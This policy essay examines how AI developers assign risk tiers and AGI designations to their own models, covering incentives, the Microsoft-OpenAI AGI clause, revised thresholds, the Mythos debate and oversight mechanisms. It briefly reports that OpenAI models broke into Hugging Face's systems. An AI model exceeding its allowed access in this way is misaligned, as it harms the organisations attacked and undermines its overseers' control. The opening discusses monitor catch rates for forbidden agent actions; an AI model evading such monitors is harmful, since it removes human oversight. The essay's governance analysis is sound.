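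A tier could therefore require a monitor to pass a test with each new model. For example, a company might forbid large-scale internal use of any agent with dangerous hacking ability unless monitors catch at least 95% of the forbidden actions that testers ask the agent to attempt. If a new model's reasoning is harder to read and the catch rate falls to 60%, the company can't use that model at scale, even if its general ability has hardly changed. The length of the delay depends on whether researchers have already developed another way to monitor the model.

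Bowman suggested judging such rules by imagining that a rival adopts the policy and puts someone who thinks most worries about AGI are nonsense in charge of it. A good policy should still make the rival behave safely, or at least make any failure obvious. A sceptic could postpone a rule tied to Exceptional AGI for years by denying that any system had reached that level, but would find it harder to explain away a monitor that missed 40% of the forbidden actions in a test.

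## Developers' incentives when they grade their own models

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each decide which risk tier their own models have reached, and the decision affects their earnings. A high tier means paying for safeguards, often delays the launch, and can bring legal trouble if the company then fails to follow its policy. A high place on a capability ladder costs almost nothing and can attract investors, staff and customers. If developers cared only about money, they would readily rate their models high on capability ladders but be reluctant to assign them a high risk tier.

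Some incentives push in the opposite direction. A high risk tier can advertise a model, because calling a model dangerous usually implies that it is powerful. Claiming to have reached AGI can encourage lawmakers who want to restrict AI, such as Sanders and Casar, and annoy the public. Siegler thought OpenAI saw no downside to using AGI as a marketing term, but expected such claims to do nothing to calm a growing backlash against AI.

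### When it pays to designate

Suppose a company isn't sure whether its new model has crossed a capability threshold. If it considers only its own income, it will make the designation when:

p × d × L > C − A

Here p is the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, and d is the chance that outsiders find out if the company keeps quiet about it. L is what the company would then lose in fines, customers and trust. C is the cost of the safeguards and the delay, and A is the value of the publicity.

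In an invented example, being found out would cost the company $1 billion, and the publicity is worth $20 million. The safeguards cost $200 million if the company has to build them from scratch and $50 million if they are mostly ready:

| Situation | Cost after publicity (C − A) | Chance that outsiders find out | How sure the company must be before it designates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | $180 million | 20% | 90% |
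| Safeguards mostly ready | $30 million | 20% | 15% |
| Safeguards not ready, but outsiders test the model | $180 million | 50% | 36% |

A company can more easily be cautious when its safeguards are already in place, which may help explain why Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them. If the safeguards aren't ready, the company has a reason to wait until it is nearly certain before concluding that a model needs them.

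The formula leaves out harm to everyone else, though the people making these decisions presumably care about it. The expected-harm rule for placing a threshold counts that harm, so the two rules can lead to different decisions about the same model, and that difference is the company's conflict of interest.

A developer usually has almost nothing to lose by claiming that its model is AGI, so even a little publicity makes the claim worthwhile. The claim is also unlikely to be exposed as false, since nobody can disprove it while people disagree about what AGI means.

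### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

For several years, a great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI claimed to have reached AGI. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that when Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to bring in money. By 2023, OpenAI's website stated that its nonprofit board would decide when the company had "attained AGI". Microsoft's licences would not cover AGI systems.

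The board had six members at the time, three of whom worked for OpenAI, according to VentureBeat. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, saw no legal obstacle to letting a board decide whether to declare AGI, but thought Microsoft's interest in profit could conflict directly with the nonprofit's mission. Declaring AGI would have benefited OpenAI at Microsoft's expense, because OpenAI could then have kept its most valuable technology to itself.

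The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which refers to "most economically valuable work", was too loose for a contract of this size. In December 2024, The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. According to the documents, a 2023 agreement specified that OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029.

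This definition has little to do with breadth of ability, since a narrow system that sold well could have met it and a general one that was too expensive to run could have failed. It protected Microsoft, whose rights would not end until OpenAI could pay its investors in full.

Microsoft (2025) announced new terms that October. Until then OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would do so too early, according to Fortune (2025). Under the new terms, an independent panel of experts had to verify any declaration. Several things depended on the outcome:

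- OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its exclusive right to host OpenAI's models for software developers, would last until AGI.
- Microsoft could use OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until the end of 2030, whichever came first.

Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including any models that came after AGI. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that the companies did not disclose who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would apply. In a joint statement in February 2026, Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed.

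Microsoft and OpenAI replaced those terms two months later. Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27 that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive.

| Terms | Who would decide | What AGI would have changed |
|---|---|---|
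| 2023, from OpenAI's website | OpenAI's board | Microsoft gets no licence to the AGI system |
| October 2025 | OpenAI, with a panel to verify | Revenue sharing, exclusivity and access to research methods end |
| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing in the published terms |

The April announcement doesn't mention AGI, and Willison concluded that the clause was dead. But the announcement also omits Microsoft's rights to the research methods, so the contract may still refer to AGI. In September, Brockman said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, which suggests that no such reference remains.

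The clause's history does not fit well with the prediction that companies grade themselves generously on ladders. OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI for as long as the clause lasted, but never did. This is probably because Microsoft had an equally strong reason to object, and negotiated first for a definition and then for a panel. Under the new terms, nobody stood to lose money if OpenAI declared AGI, and just over four months later its president welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". OpenAI's models had also improved a good deal by then, so the timing is only weak evidence that the contract had held the company back.

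### Thresholds that change as models approach them

If developers are reluctant to place models in high tiers, we would expect them to be tempted to loosen or remove a threshold when a model gets close to it. The clearest example is Anthropic's old AI research threshold. If a model could do the job of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Williams and Freund note that version 3 of the policy dropped both the threshold and this commitment. Anthropic published version 3 in February 2026, the same month it released Claude Opus 4.6. It had placed that model below the old threshold mainly on the basis of a staff survey.

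The same revision removed cyber operations from the list of dangers under assessment. Anthropic gave no explanation in the policy. Williams and Freund suggest that the company may have decided that cyberattacks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Six weeks later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability.

OpenAI has made similar changes. It removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, which made tests for that danger voluntary instead of mandatory, according to Fortune. Mowshowitz warned in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework's own list of changes was incomplete. In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework again as its models approached or reached the Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

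An innocent explanation for this timing is that staff learn most about a threshold when they first have to apply it, so they discover its faults when a model is close to it. If this were the whole explanation, some revisions should make the rules stricter, and some did. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added its tracked capability levels, and Anthropic allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to demand an outside review of any Risk Report.

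These additions burden the developers less than the removed requirements would have. Anthropic's models were still far below the new weapons threshold two months after it took effect, and a model at one of Google DeepMind's tracked levels needs a review but no safety case. The affirmative case for AI research would have been difficult to write and might have been due soon. The pattern therefore fits self-interest better than learning alone, although a handful of revisions is too few to be sure.

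### Clauses about competitors

A developer can also keep its thresholds but lower the safeguards they require. Anthropic's first policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The conditions in version 2 were much weaker. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, but it would also have had to press the American government to regulate.

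Williams and Freund explain that before version 3 of its policy, Anthropic started with strong future protections and could weaken them if rivals did not have similar ones. Under version 3, it starts with weaker protections and adds to them if rivals do so too, or if it has a clear lead.

OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025, and Fortune reported that it drew criticism. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company must first "rigorously confirm" that the risks have changed. This condition is sensible, like the clause's others, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has been met.

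Even if every company applies such a clause honestly, the total risk can grow. Suppose each developer may release a model as long as it adds no more than 10% to the existing risk. After ten releases that each add the full 10%, the risk is about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) its original level, even though every developer followed the rule. A limit on total risk would have stopped the series early.

Williams and Freund also point out that if a company can proceed only by showing that its model adds little risk, it has a reason to argue that the addition is small even when it isn't. They think it was more honest for Anthropic to drop its promise to pause than to keep it and rely on this exception.

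Conversely, if a rival introduces a significantly better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic promises "a significant effort" to match it, but does not promise to delay a model until it has done so.

### Designations that cost the developer something

Developers do sometimes choose the higher tier when the evidence is unclear, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did with ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's handling of Astra is stronger evidence of this, because the safeguards were not ready and the decision was expensive.

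In August 2026, OpenAI waited only a day before telling the public that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) said the measures that followed, including the pause in OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run, suggest that containing autonomous models may now require substantial computing resources.

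A purely self-interested company might have waited for clearer results, but concealment was riskier than usual. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems only weeks earlier, and Axios described growing scrutiny of the whole industry. Both d and L in the formula were therefore higher. OpenAI also gained some publicity. Its staff may simply have been worried, too, and we can't distinguish that motive from the others using the public record.

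### Was the Mythos announcement marketing?

An argument about Claude Mythos Preview centred on the value of that publicity. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic said the model was a leap forward in finding and exploiting software flaws. Although no risk tier required it to, Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing that included up to $100 million in credits for using its models.

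Sceptics suspected that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos was a sales pitch. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a critic who thought the announcement "smells overhyped", because outsiders could not test the model and Anthropic had not made clear how much people had helped it. Wiblin had helped raise the alarm in a video, but then, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, put the odds that people had overstated the model's abilities at 50/50.

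Some outsiders could test Claude Mythos Preview. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on one of these simulations, where no other model had succeeded.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence in June and examined Anthropic's two claims separately. To measure how well models exploit known flaws, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

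Some people who had seen no difference between the two models were looking at an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. Others relied on benchmarks that both models had nearly saturated.

The evidence about finding new flaws was less clear:

| Evidence | For a leap | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws recorded by 21 organisations | 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% in May | Project Glasswing also greatly increased spending on the search |
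| Reports from software companies | Mozilla rated the model as highly as elite security researchers | It found no entirely new types of flaw for Mozilla |
| curl, a heavily checked piece of software | – | One minor flaw and four false alarms |
| Older and smaller models | – | A start-up reported that some could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased |

Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. Mythos Preview's main advantages were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws mattered, which still saves people a lot of work.

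Anthropic's announcement was therefore accurate about exploiting flaws and probably too strong about finding them. The danger was real, but Anthropic could still have had a commercial motive for publicizing it. Eight weeks after the announcement, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing for a public share sale, and a reputation for having the most powerful model would be useful to a company preparing to sell shares. But Anthropic also gave up sales by restricting the model, and it gave access to testers who might have embarrassed it. curl's lead maintainer said publicly that Mythos Preview was no better than earlier tools.

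### What the planned share sale changed

Anthropic has long warned the public that AI could be catastrophic. The State of AI, a news site, argues that these warnings used to have few downsides for the company and even helped its image. A description of risk in a prospectus, the document in which a company describes itself to investors, is a legal statement. If managers leave out a serious risk they know about, investors may be able to sue.

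The changes in Anthropic's filings fit this argument. The company first warned that it might fail to notice a significant acceleration in its research, then disclosed within two weeks that it had met its AI research threshold. According to Zinner, it also warned investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as it uses Claude to speed up its own work.

Anthropic's safety policy requires it to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses much greater risks than those it has already analysed. A determination based on future models does not clearly trigger that rule. The securities filing probably made the news public sooner than the safety policy would have. METR's reviews may also have contributed, since METR had published its doubts five days earlier.

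This designation can also be read less favorably, as a claim about growth, because investors may welcome the news that a company's AI is improving twice as fast as before. It also set no deadlines for new safeguards. When a designation attracts investors and requires little of the company, the company has an incentive to grade generously, as it does with a capability ladder. Risk warnings in a prospectus also protect the company, which can later point out that it told investors what might go wrong. That encourages companies to list many vague dangers more than to report precise results.

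### How the written policies score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), published in December by the nonprofit SaferAI, measures how much twelve companies' safety policies commit them to do. It grades each policy on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company, it gives a score, supporting quotations and suggestions on every criterion.

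Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 54%, the score a company would get if it copied the best practice among the twelve companies on every criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
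| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

The wide gap in governance matters most for self-grading. Companies can copy good governance from older industries without any scientific advance, but few have. Seven of the twelve scored zero for internal audits, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Many used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, so an outsider often can't tell whether a company has kept its promise.

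Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written, so a careful company with a short policy would score badly. They checked whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. They took their criteria from an earlier framework by their co-author Campos, and other experts might weight them differently. Two months later, Anthropic replaced the policy that had scored 34%.

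### Outside evaluators

In the invented example, raising the chance of exposure from 20% to 50% lowered the certainty the company needed from 90% to 36%. Outside evaluators can have this effect if they see enough and can speak freely. Anthropic has good rules on paper for the reviewers of its Risk Reports. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them, and they can publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information.

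The weakness is that a review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for one or if a heavily redacted report covers a model that has passed the AI research threshold. The yearly outside check covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. METR's work at Anthropic showed how useful fuller access can be, but also that a company can redact much of what an evaluator finds.

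An evaluator that depends on a company's invitation also has a reason to be lenient, which a legal right of access would remove. Another approach, suggested by the Microsoft contract, is to give a say to someone who loses if the grade is wrong. For example, an insurer that had to pay for damage caused by a model would want to assess the model's risk tier itself.

### Disclosure laws

California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. In the invented example, adding $1 million to the $1 billion loss lowers the certainty the company needs from 90% to 89.9%. Bad publicity from a violation would matter far more than the fine.

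The law could also encourage vague policies, because a company can violate only what it has promised, and a precise policy creates more legal exposure than a vague one. Like Anthropic, OpenAI now publishes a separate document for legal purposes, and says its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. This lets a company keep its ambitious goals in a separate document from its enforceable promises.

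The European Union's Code of Practice deals with this problem better. Companies that sign it must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria, so they can't avoid an obligation by leaving a subject out of the framework.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees are often the first to know that a grade is too low. Anthropic lets staff report suspected violations anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the officer in charge of the policy. It promises to protect them from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of a former employer, to stop them from raising safety concerns in public.

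Until July 2026, Anthropic had to share its complete Risk Reports with all employees who had regular clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 people, while the others receive a version with some material removed. Anthropic says it made the change because the company is growing and some of the information is very sensitive. The change lowers the risk of a leak to competitors, but it reduces the number of people who could notice and report a misleading public version.

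The company's board can change any of these promises in the next revision of the policy. A legal right would be harder to remove and would also protect employees of developers that have made no such promises.

### Fixed wording for thresholds

Developers have to be able to rewrite their thresholds, because a ban on doing so would preserve bad ones, such as Anthropic's original threshold for autonomous replication.

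A company could avoid changing the test in the middle of an assessment by grading each model under the policy wording in force when its training began. If the wording later changed, the company could publish a second grade under the new wording beside the first, so that readers could see the effect of the revision directly. Anthropic keeps a dated list of revisions to its policy, but the entry for version 3 only refers readers to a summary elsewhere.

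Anthropic narrowed its AI research threshold the month before its August 2026 Risk Report. The report would have been a good place to add a paragraph on whether the company's models crossed the threshold under the April wording. If the answer had been the same under both wordings, readers would have had little reason to suspect that Anthropic had moved the threshold to avoid crossing it.
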